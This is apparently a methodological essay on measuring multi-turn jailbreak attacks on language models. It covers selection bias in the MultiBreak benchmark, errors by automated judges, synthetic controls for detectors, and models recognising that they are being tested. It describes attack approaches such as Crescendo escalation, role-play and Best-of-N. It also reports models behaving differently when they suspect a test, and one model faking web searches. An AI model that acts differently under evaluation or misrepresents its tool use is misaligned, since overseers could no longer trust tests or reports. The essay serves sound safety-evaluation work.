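None of the ten tested models was used to select the prompts, so lucky successes during selection can't explain the higher rates. Prompts that succeed against several models are also stronger against others. Still, selection alone raised the rate by 29 points, with the same tested models and the same pool. Ranking purely by success also removed more than a fifth of the goals.

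### How MultiBreak selects its conversations

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected for successful attacks at every stage of building a much larger set. They collected attacks from five multi-turn datasets, including MHJ (which contains only successful attacks), and goals from nine single-message datasets. When several attacks were nearly identical, they kept the most successful. They then tested the attacks on seven commercial models and dropped the attacks that rarely worked. This left 2,201 multi-turn prompts and 3,010 goals.

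Three language models, fine-tuned on these prompts, wrote new attacks of two to six user messages. Each attack was a fixed script that did not adapt to the replies. Song and colleagues ran every candidate on four open models and had two model judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, assess the responses. A simple program that recognises refusals removed further candidates. They calculated how often the candidate succeeded across all pairs of model and judge, and measured how similar it was to the original goal, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Each candidate then had one of three outcomes:

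- They accepted it if its success rate was at least 75% and its similarity to the goal at least 0.5.
- They had another model rewrite it if it was similar enough and fell short of 75%, but the pairs disagreed (a standard deviation of at least 0.2). They accepted a rewritten version that reached 75%.
- They discarded it otherwise.

With one verdict from each of eight pairs, a single success already gives a standard deviation of 0.33. Nearly every candidate that stayed on its goal and worked even once was therefore rewritten, and the rewriting model produced five to ten versions of each. The published procedure requires rewritten versions to pass the success threshold again, but not the similarity check.

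Song and colleagues added the accepted attacks to the training data, removed the achieved goals from the list, and fine-tuned the generators again. The final set has 10,389 attacks on 2,665 goals. Presumably no candidate passed for the 345 missing goals, so the set may lack the goals that models resist best. With Llama Guard as judge, the starting prompts succeeded 10.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, and the final set succeeded 68.2% of the time against the same model.

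The next table compares MultiBreak with the most successful of four older multi-turn sets, using one try per attack.

| Tested model | MultiBreak, Llama Guard | Best older set, Llama Guard | MultiBreak, GPT-4o-mini | Best older set, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 29.3% | 26.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 48.8% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
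| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 40.1% | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 40.2% | 80.4% | 70.1% |

MultiBreak's headline gains of 54.0 points on DeepSeek-R1 and 34.6 on GPT-4.1-mini were both measured with Llama Guard as the judge. Its average lead across the five models is 34.6 points with Llama Guard and 6.5 with GPT-4o-mini. All four older sets supplied starting prompts for MultiBreak, so it is partly being compared with sets whose most successful attacks were used to build it.

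### Overlap between selection and evaluation

The two judges in that table also selected the attacks. An attack that one of them wrongly counted as a success was more likely to enter the set, and that judge may repeat the mistake in the evaluation. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer judges. MultiBreak had led in all ten combinations of model and judge, but with the new judges an older set scored higher in at least four. Against Llama 3.1 8B, for example, MultiBreak's success rate was 58.6% and an older set's was 60.4% under one new judge, and the rates were 48.8% and 53.7% under the other. Much of MultiBreak's advantage therefore depends on using the judges that selected its attacks.

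The overlap between models is less direct, but all five tested models were related to models used in the selection. The four open models used to select the new attacks included a Llama 3 model and Qwen2.5. The tested DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, and Qwen3 is the successor to Qwen2.5. Earlier GPT and Gemini models had filtered the starting prompts. Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this kind of iterative selection introduces bias, and they cite work on measuring and correcting it, but they do not correct their own rates.

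Song and colleagues' results on 50 new goals give some idea of how the generators perform without selection. They took these goals from another dataset and chose ones unlike the existing goals. New attacks of two to six messages succeeded between 14.8% and 20.8% of the time, depending on the model. Unfamiliar goals are presumably harder for the generators, and 50 is a small number, so selection does not explain the whole difference from MultiBreak's rates. On a fixed development set with more familiar goals, one generator's success rate against one model exceeded 50% by the fifth round. Song and colleagues don't report how many candidates the generators wrote in total, so readers can't calculate the acceptance rate.

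### Balance across topics and approaches

MultiBreak has a diversity score of 0.94, while the older sets score between 0.68 and 0.84. The score is the entropy of the set over 26 harm categories, divided by the highest possible entropy. MultiBreak's score is equivalent to an even spread over about 21 categories, compared with about 14 for MHJ. An even spread is useful for finding failures, but nothing suggests that attackers spread their attempts evenly.

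The score also doesn't measure how varied the approaches are. Song and colleagues list how many attacks use each of seven approaches, and two of them, gradual escalation and role-play or staged scenes, account for 91% of the attacks. The same entropy calculation gives 0.51 for approaches, which is equivalent to using fewer than three approaches equally often.

An appendix compares the topics of the original goals with those of the final set, using nine broader categories. Regulated advice, such as medical or financial guidance, rose from 8.2% to 24.8%, and cyber intrusion from 10.0% to 16.2%. Fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.23. Song and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how hard the categories are to attack rather than to a fault in the generators. This is plausible, but keeping only successful attacks would have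 this effect, since categories where attacks succeed more easily fill up faster. The paper also concludes that the order of the categories stayed the same, but in its own figures advice went from seventh place to first, and fraud from first to about fifth.

### The case for difficult sets

Difficult attack sets can distinguish between models that are both safe most of the time. Suppose two assistants fail on 1% and 2% of the attacks in an ordinary set. With 500 attacks, that means about 5 and 10 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. If a harder set raised the rates to 20% and 40%, the expected counts would be 100 and 200, which would leave no doubt about which assistant is safer on those attacks. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had replaced one of its tests because recent models handled the old set almost perfectly, so the test could no longer detect small improvements.

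The argument holds only up to a point, because a set in which almost every attack succeeds distinguishes models no better than one in which almost every attack fails. In Zhang and colleagues' single-message test, ranking attacks by success distinguished fewer pairs of models than choosing them at random. In their multi-turn test, ranking by success distinguished 32 pairs, compared with 31 for random choice, and the method that first took one attack per goal distinguished 36. Some selection can therefore help, but a higher success rate is a poor guide to how well a set distinguishes models.

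Builders can also rightly reply that finding failures doesn't require a representative sample, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues exempt existence proofs from their criticism. Rerunning a successful attack is still useful because it shows whether the attack works reliably or only 5% of the time, and these cases may call for different repairs.

Neither argument supports the claim that attackers succeed as often as the selected attacks do. A higher success rate also doesn't make a set a more accurate measurement. A ranking from a difficult set applies to difficult attacks, and the order may differ on the mix that customers use. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark in five ways and found similar rankings of ten models, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. But they compared each version with another set selected for success, so the result doesn't show that an unselected set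 would give the same ranking.

OpenAI makes this distinction in its own documents. It says that it built its tests for GPT-5.5 Instant around cases where its existing models still fell short, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. A developer who wants both a sensitive comparison and an estimate for real users should also use separate prompt sets, since one set can rarely provide both.

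### When the selecting model looks weaker than a newcomer

Suppose the bookshop wants to compare its assistant with one from a supplier. Both give away the ending in 14% of the 1,000 candidate conversations, and each has 200 candidates that work against it half the time. But the assistants' weaknesses are unrelated, so a candidate that is strong against one is no more likely than any other to be strong against the other. The shop keeps the 140 conversations that succeed against its own assistant, then runs them again on both. Its own assistant fails 37% of the time and the supplier's 14%, although the two are equally safe.

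If *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are a candidate's chances of success against the selecting assistant and the newcomer, the newcomer's expected rate on the kept set is

E[*p*ᴬ *p*ᴮ] / E[*p*ᴬ]

This equals 37% if the two assistants have identical weaknesses and 14% if their weaknesses are unrelated. The supplier's assistant can even be worse overall and still do better on the kept set. If each candidate succeeded against it 20% of the time, it would fail more often than the shop's assistant on the whole pool (20% against 14%) but much less often on the kept set (20% against 37%).

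Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system used to construct attacks as part of the attack method. They distinguish direct attacks, which are built on the tested model itself, from transfer attacks, which are built on another model. The comparison is flawed because one of the shop's rates estimates the success of direct attacks and the other that of transfer attacks, even though both rates come from the same conversations.

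The bias can also make a new model version appear safer when it isn't. Version 2 failed every time on the kept conversations during selection, but a version 3 that behaved exactly like it would fail on only 37% of them. Rerunning version 2 on the same conversations removes this error. However, a version 3 that was equally safe overall but had different weak points would still appear to have improved.

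Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias in tests of language understanding. They filtered four test sets with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. Models dropped several places in the ranking on the sets they had filtered, except for the weakest, which were already too low to fall far. No model rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it, so small differences in score could change the ranking.

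The same problem appeared when people wrote questions to defeat a particular model. In two rounds of one such dataset, most models did about as well as guessing, while the targeted model did markedly worse. If the questions had merely been hard, the targeted model would have scored about the same as the others.

Two tests with attacks found much less bias. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without the Llama or Gemma models in the selection group and checked four models from those families. Attack success rates against these models fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and only one model moved in the ranking, by one place. The drops are in the direction that bias would produce, but they are small. Three of the four rates were above 90%, which left little room for an effect, and none of the four models had been in the selection group.

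Song and colleagues ran a second version of their procedure with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the only model selecting attacks, then tested the resulting 880 attacks on it and on GPT-5. With Llama Guard as judge, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B and 32.4% against GPT-5. The MHJ attacks succeeded 25.2% and 8.7% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two models was therefore smaller on the new set, whereas bias against GPT-OSS-20B would have widened it. However, the two models come from the same company and may share weaknesses, and a single pair is limited evidence.

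These results are compatible because Phang and colleagues filtered attacks with one model at a time and tested that same model, while Zhang and colleagues selected attacks on four models and tested others. Selecting attacks on a single model with unusual weaknesses should produce the strongest bias. A developer can't assume the bias is small without testing for it.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to select attacks on one group of models and test on another. Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it. They also suggest selecting with several different models, which would spread the disadvantage among them but require more computation. The test group should also exclude close relatives of the models used for selection. If the bookshop selects attacks on version 2 of its assistant, the set isn't neutral between version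 3 and the supplier's product. Selection and testing should use different judges, and the generator shouldn't be fine-tuned on successful attacks against the test models, because that adapts it to those models even if nobody filters its output afterwards.

The developer should also rerun every kept conversation and exclude the tries used for selection from the reported success rate. Several reruns can distinguish strong conversations from weak ones that succeeded by luck. If the shop reruns its 140 conversations ten times each and keeps those that succeed at least three times, it retains about 95 of the 100 strong ones and probably none of the 40 weak ones. Because these reruns are now part of the selection, the shop has to measure the success rate on a new set of tries.

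Rerunning the kept conversations can't recover the success rate of the original pool. Suppose the shop had also generated 9,000 conversations that never work. It would have kept the same 140, with the same 37% success rate on the rerun, but the pool's rate would have been 1.4% instead of 14%. The shop therefore needs to keep the rejected conversations, or at least a random sample of them. It can then use the selected set to look for weaknesses and the unfiltered pool to estimate a rate.

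Acceptance rates let outsiders distinguish these cases even if the shop never releases the pool. When each candidate gets one try, the acceptance rate is simply the pool's success rate. With several tries or rewriting, readers also need the number of tries, the number of rewritten versions and the rule for keeping them. The shop should publish the figures for each attack type, as in this breakdown of the 1,000 candidates:

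| | Asks outright | Claims to have read the book | Claims to be checking for a child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Kept after one try | 25 | 90 | 25 | 140 |
| Acceptance rate | 5% | 30% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Success on rerun | 5% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Share of kept set | 18% | 64% | 18% | 100% |

Half of the shop's real customers ask outright who the murderer is. The same question appears in half of the candidate conversations, but in only 18% of those kept. Reweighting the types to their original shares would lower the rerun rate from 37% to about 24%, still well above 14%, because selection also favoured the stronger conversations within each type.

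## Errors from the judge and from artificial harmless conversations

Every success rate in the bookshop's table depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. If the judge errs more often on generated conversations than on human ones, the two sets will show different success rates even when the assistant is equally safe against both.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. If a share *r* of all attacks really succeed, the judge correctly counts TPR × *r* of them and wrongly adds FPR × (1 − *r*). Chouldechova and colleagues add the two parts:

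expected ASR = TPR × *r* + FPR × (1 − *r*)

Suppose that 10% of the human attacks and 10% of the synthetic ones actually get the ending out of the assistant, and that the judge recognises 90% of these successes in both sets. The judge's false positive rate is 5% on the human conversations, so the shop measures a success rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. On the synthetic conversations the false positive rate is 15%, so the shop measures 0.9 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 22.5%. The measured rates differ by nine percentage points, although the true success rate is 10% in both sets.

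Longer conversations alone could produce such a gap. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and one flagged reply makes the whole conversation count as a success, it will wrongly count as successes about 5% of failed attacks with five replies and about 15% of those with sixteen. The judge's error rate can also depend on the kind of reply. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. A generator that draws unusual replies from the tested model could cause more such errors.

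False positives inflate the measured success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% overstates any true success rate below one third and understates any rate above it. It also shrinks differences between assistants, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 10 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.5 points.

A judge that is equally accurate on human and synthetic conversations can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. The developer therefore needs the judge's TPR and FPR for human conversations and for synthetic ones.

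### How large the errors are

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested eight automated judges on the same responses. The responses came from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B under an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successful attacks (4.6%). The error rates below are calculated from the published counts for four of the judges.

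| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 2% of the failed attacks but still overstated the success rate by more than a third. OpenAI Moderation missed almost three quarters of the successful attacks, but its false positives offset these misses, so its success rate was closer to the human-judged rate. A judge's success rate can therefore be close to the human-judged rate even when most of the attacks it flags are failures.

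The errors also differed between the two models. According to the human labels, 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 succeeded, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, so it made Llama 3 look safer (1.9% against 4.4% for Llama 2). OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

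The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of them were requests for misinformation. A judge with this weakness will miss more successes on any set that contains more such requests. In Amazon's comparison, misinformation was far more common among the human openings than among the synthetic ones, so such a judge would have understated the success rate more for the human openings.

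Some of these apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. When someone asks for fake news and the model writes an obvious joke, it has complied but probably hasn't hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking they counted any compliant instructions, even ones that wouldn't work. A different rule would have produced different error rates. The cutoff also matters. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

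### A test on hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined how well judges perform when the attack, the tested model or the harmful request changes. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant harmful. The researchers then compared four judges' verdicts with the human labels on 2,746 of these responses. Half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

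Changing any of the three conditions changed the judges' performance:

- **Attack.** On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method. Guessing gives 0.50.
- **Tested model.** When the attacker simply repeated the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% on Gemma 27B.
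- **Request.** Average accuracy over all 100 requests was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. On the 41 easiest requests it was 70%, though the researchers identified these from the same labels, which flatters the result.

These figures look bad partly because of how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful, because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits 22%.) StrongREJECT had therefore already misclassified every harmless response used to test the four judges.

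A judge's accuracy on all responses could be much higher than its accuracy on those StrongREJECT flags. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 10% of responses, and 22% of those are harmful. Another judge correctly labels 57% of both the harmful and the harmless responses in this group. The remaining responses are all harmless, and it labels 99% of them correctly. These easy refusals raise its overall accuracy to about 95%, which fits the good agreement with people that earlier studies reported, but it still measures a success rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 2.2%.

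The filter also hides missed successes, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rated safe. The study corrects its success rates by multiplying them by the share of judged successes that people confirmed, which removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), missed successes outnumbered false positives. One person labelled 618 mostly difficult responses without seeing the automatic verdict and counted 494 successes. The judge counted 402, which included only 69% of those the person found. Lowering every automatic rate by a fixed amount would therefore sometimes make the rate less accurate.

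Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. Best-of-N, an attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, varies the characters in a request and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. False positives would similarly inflate the measured success rate of a generator that retries more often than people do.

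Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. Three of the four judges were right on 51% to 59% of all responses, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong.

### Checking the judge on both sets

To measure the judge's errors, the shop can draw a random sample from each set and have people label it without knowing the judge's verdict or whether a conversation is human or synthetic. The samples have to include conversations that the judge counted as failures, or the shop can't estimate the TPR. If each sample had 100 attacks that people labeled as failures, and the false positive rates were 5% and 15%, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points. But with a true success rate of 10%, a sample with 100 failures would contain only about 11 successes, far too few to estimate the TPR. To find more,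 the shop can label extra conversations that the judge counted as successes, as long as it weights the results back to their original proportions.

People need the whole conversation to judge a response. In the validation described in *MUSE* (2026), the judge received single responses from longer attacks, without the earlier messages. The bookshop's list of characters would look innocent on its own, because only the earlier messages show why leaving out the doctor matters.

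At least two people should label some of the conversations independently. In *MUSE*, the judge and the human labels had a kappa of 0.61 on whether a response fully complied. Two people had a kappa of only 0.56, on a smaller sample of 50 responses. Without the second person's labels, a reader might have blamed the judge for a disagreement that also exists between people.

For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people labelled the same 40 responses, and each of the other 819 was labelled by one person. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two narrower judgments behind it. Having several people label only a shared sample is a sensible compromise that saves work, but the sample should contain both human and synthetic conversations, since people may find one kind harder to judge.

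*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to make this comparison. A person labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, with extra responses near the judge's cutoff. The researchers estimated that using human labels would shift the conditions' success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points. The main rankings did not change, but the gap between the two most affected conditions changed by 10.6 points. The same check on human and synthetic attacks would show whether the difference in their measured success rates came from the judge's errors. A developer who knows the error rates for each set can also invert the formula to correct the measured rates.

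### Harmless conversations that are too easy to recognise

Developers also use attack conversations to test detectors, which are programs that flag attacks so that the system can block them. A detector that flags every conversation catches every attack, so the test also needs harmless conversations, called controls, to measure how often the detector flags one by mistake (a false positive). Developers can generate controls as easily as attacks, but poor controls can make a detector look far better than it is.

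Sheta, Deuja and colleagues measured this effect in September with a detector called GradSafe (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant reply that starts with "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to require similar changes, so GradSafe treats a close match to those changes as a warning. Sheta and colleagues scored every run of up to three consecutive user messages and used the highest score for the whole conversation.

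The attacks were the 537 human conversations in MHJ. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written 183 synthetic controls, most with only two turns, about topics such as cooking and travel. For comparison, Sheta and colleagues drew 2,000 real conversations from WildChat and matched them to the attacks in length.

| | Synthetic controls | WildChat controls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 183 | 2,000 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
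| False positives at the cutoff chosen on synthetic controls | 8.7% | 90.9% |

A company that had chosen its cutoff using the synthetic conversations would have blocked nine out of ten WildChat users. Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept the WildChat conversations that contain jailbreak templates. But even if a tenth of the sample were real attacks and the detector flagged them all, it would still have flagged about 90% of the rest.

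The synthetic controls are both blander and shorter than the real ones, so the comparison mixes two effects. A longer conversation has more chances to produce at least one high score, so the short controls were less likely to produce one, whatever they were about. Testing synthetic controls of the same length as the attacks would separate the two effects.

Length may also have affected another of their results. They generated 149 successful attacks with Crescendo, a method in which a language model escalates from innocent questions. The detector usually scored these attacks lower than the ordinary chats used as controls (AUROC 0.31). Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacks' formal, neutral wording. But the attacks averaged about three user messages, while 63% of the controls had more than three, so the controls had more chances to score highly.

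Even human-written controls can mislead if they differ from real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set detectors to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the cutoff on real prompts brought false positives back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

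The detectors they tested included GradSafe. On Llama 3 8B, the intended 5% became 18.6% on single WildChat prompts, a much smaller rise than Sheta and colleagues found using Llama 3.1 8B on conversations. This suggests that the length or unusual blandness of the synthetic controls caused much of the larger rise, although the models and cutoffs also differed.

Harmless controls can also carry the style of the model that wrote or paraphrased them. GPT-4o mini paraphrased every harmless example in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), and the paper warns that its false positive rate describes paraphrased text. If only one class has passed through a particular model, a detector may learn to recognise that model's style. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested for such shortcuts with 18 datasets, 11 of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier identified the source dataset 96.6%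 of the time. Detectors reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

A developer can remove this shortcut by including both human and generated conversations among the attacks and among the controls. Generated controls are particularly useful for imitating the difficult features of attacks. The test set in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) combines real chats with generated harmless conversations that are long, change topic and grow more complex. False positives on these generated conversations show where a detector is weak, but the false positive rate for ordinary users has to be measured on real chats.

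### When length gives the answer away

The rule for ending a simulated attack can create another shortcut. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (June 2026) tried to predict whether an attack would succeed from how the conversation moves between topics. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and converted each message into an embedding, so that each conversation became a path through the embedding space. Each attack ended when it succeeded or after eight turns, so all the failures lasted eight turns, while the successes averaged 3.3.

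Ozmen and Majumdar's classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns from the data made almost no difference, because path length rises with every message and carries the same information. When they kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

Some of the remaining signal may not be an early warning, because if an attack succeeded on the sixth turn, the shortened conversation includes the harmful reply itself. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was 0.61. Equalising the lengths also left only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successes, all of them slow, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that succeed quickly.

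Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones, but the same problem arises when comparing attacks with harmless chats. If the bookshop's generated attackers keep going for up to eight messages and its harmless customers stop after two, a detector can do well by counting messages.

The shop should therefore match its controls to the attacks by length and topic. Good controls would include conversations in which customers discuss the characters or ask about the sequel without wanting to know who the murderer is. The shop should also test a baseline that uses only the number of messages. Suppose 80% of the attacks contain at least four customer messages, compared with 10% of the harmless conversations. A rule that flags any conversation with four or more has an AUROC of 0.85, so a detector that scores 0.87 on the same data adds very little. The rule would score 0.5 on a set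 with matched lengths. The shop would still need an unmatched sample of its own chats to learn how many customers the detector would wrongly block, because most real customers may leave after two messages.

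## When the tested model can tell that a conversation is artificial

The tested model can also pick up on clues that a conversation is artificial. Suppose a generated bookshop customer writes flawless paragraphs, gives 12345 as her order number and has an account named Test User. The assistant might infer that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and guard the ending more carefully than it would with a real customer. It might instead become more compliant if it decides that the test is about following instructions.

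Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time when the assistant takes them for real and 5% of the time when it recognises a test. It recognises 60% of the synthetic attacks as tests and mistakes 10% of the human ones for tests. The success rate is then 11% for synthetic attacks and 18.5% for human ones. If recognition is the only difference between the two sets, the gap is

synthetic ASR − human ASR = (*g* − *h*) × (*v* − *u*)

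where *g* and *h* are the shares of synthetic and human attacks that the model takes for tests, *v* is the success rate when it does so, and *u* is the success rate when it doesn't. Here this gives 0.5 × (5% − 20%) = −7.5 points.

If these figures hold for every attack type, the synthetic rate is 11% for each. Reweighting the types then can't change the overall rate, because the bias is within each type. Under the formula, recognition doesn't bias the measured rate if the model suspects human attacks as often as synthetic ones, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its replies.

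### What studies of recognition measure

Studies measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it mentions being tested without being asked, and whether it behaves differently as a result. A model can do well on one measure and show no sign of recognizing the test on another. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention, unprompted, that it might be in a test, but both models could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

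The number of unprompted mentions also depends on how much of the model's reasoning researchers can read. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 in which 5.1% of the full reasoning texts showed clear signs of recognition, but only 2.6% of the summaries did.

A model's recognition that a conversation is artificial may not appear in its output. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used activation probes to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified current safety tests as tests. This shows that the model's activations contain the distinction, but not that the distinction affects the model's behaviour. Recognition biases the attack success rate only if it changes behaviour, and measuring that change requires comparing outcomes.

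### Replaying real conversations

One way to avoid artificial users is to reuse messages that real people wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way to see how accurate the predictions had been.

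The data consisted of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. To measure recognition, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the replies and separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify the conversations as real use or tests. The table also uses a figure from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

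| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Unprompted mention of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic |
| Standard tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The classifier relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The standard tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit cheating or scheming, but no generated attack conversations. The bookshop therefore can't use the figures near 100% to estimate how often its assistant would recognise a synthetic customer.

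Williams and colleagues also used Deployment Simulation to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. They compared these predictions with those from OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the categories. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the standard tests in 7 (54%). The two methods differed in five cases. Three of these concerned extremism, where the standard tests had recorded an unsafe rate of 0.0% for every model and so predicted no change.

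The Challenging Prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models misbehaved on them. The comparison therefore doesn't test real conversations against generated ones, and its result is better evidence for using a representative sample than for using human text.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same, though they were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the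 real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

### Why this works poorly for rare and new attacks

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. An attack can succeed often and still fall below that limit if few people try it. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is a skilled attack and 10% of these attacks succeed. Successful attacks then occur once in 500,000 conversations, so a random sample of 200,000 has about a 67% chance of containing none. A dataset containing only attacks would not have this problem.

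The logs also contain only what people tried on the earlier model, so they include no attempts to abuse a tool that only the new model has. The new model writes a single reply to an existing history, so the attacker can't respond to what it says, as with any fixed transcript. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but they were predicting misbehaviour in general traffic, where few users adapt their messages to get past a refusal. OpenAI presents Deployment Simulation as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement.

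Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on recent OpenAI traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat. The WildChat predictions still correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

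Even OpenAI's own sample excludes temporary chats and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Attackers may be more likely than other users to choose these options, in which case the sample contains too few attacks.

### Making generated audits more realistic

Developers who need rare or new attacks still have to generate them, so some have tried to remove the signs of a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes to the company's auditing tool, in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. A second model now checks the auditor's actions before they reach the tested model and sends any that look implausible back to be rewritten. The researchers also revised the scenario descriptions, for example by adding specific names and places so that the auditor had less to invent.

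On Claude models, the rewritten descriptions reduced unprompted recognition by a median of 21.7%, the realism check reduced it by 37.2%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%. Anthropic developed the changes by looking at what models said about being tested, and acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduce unspoken recognition.

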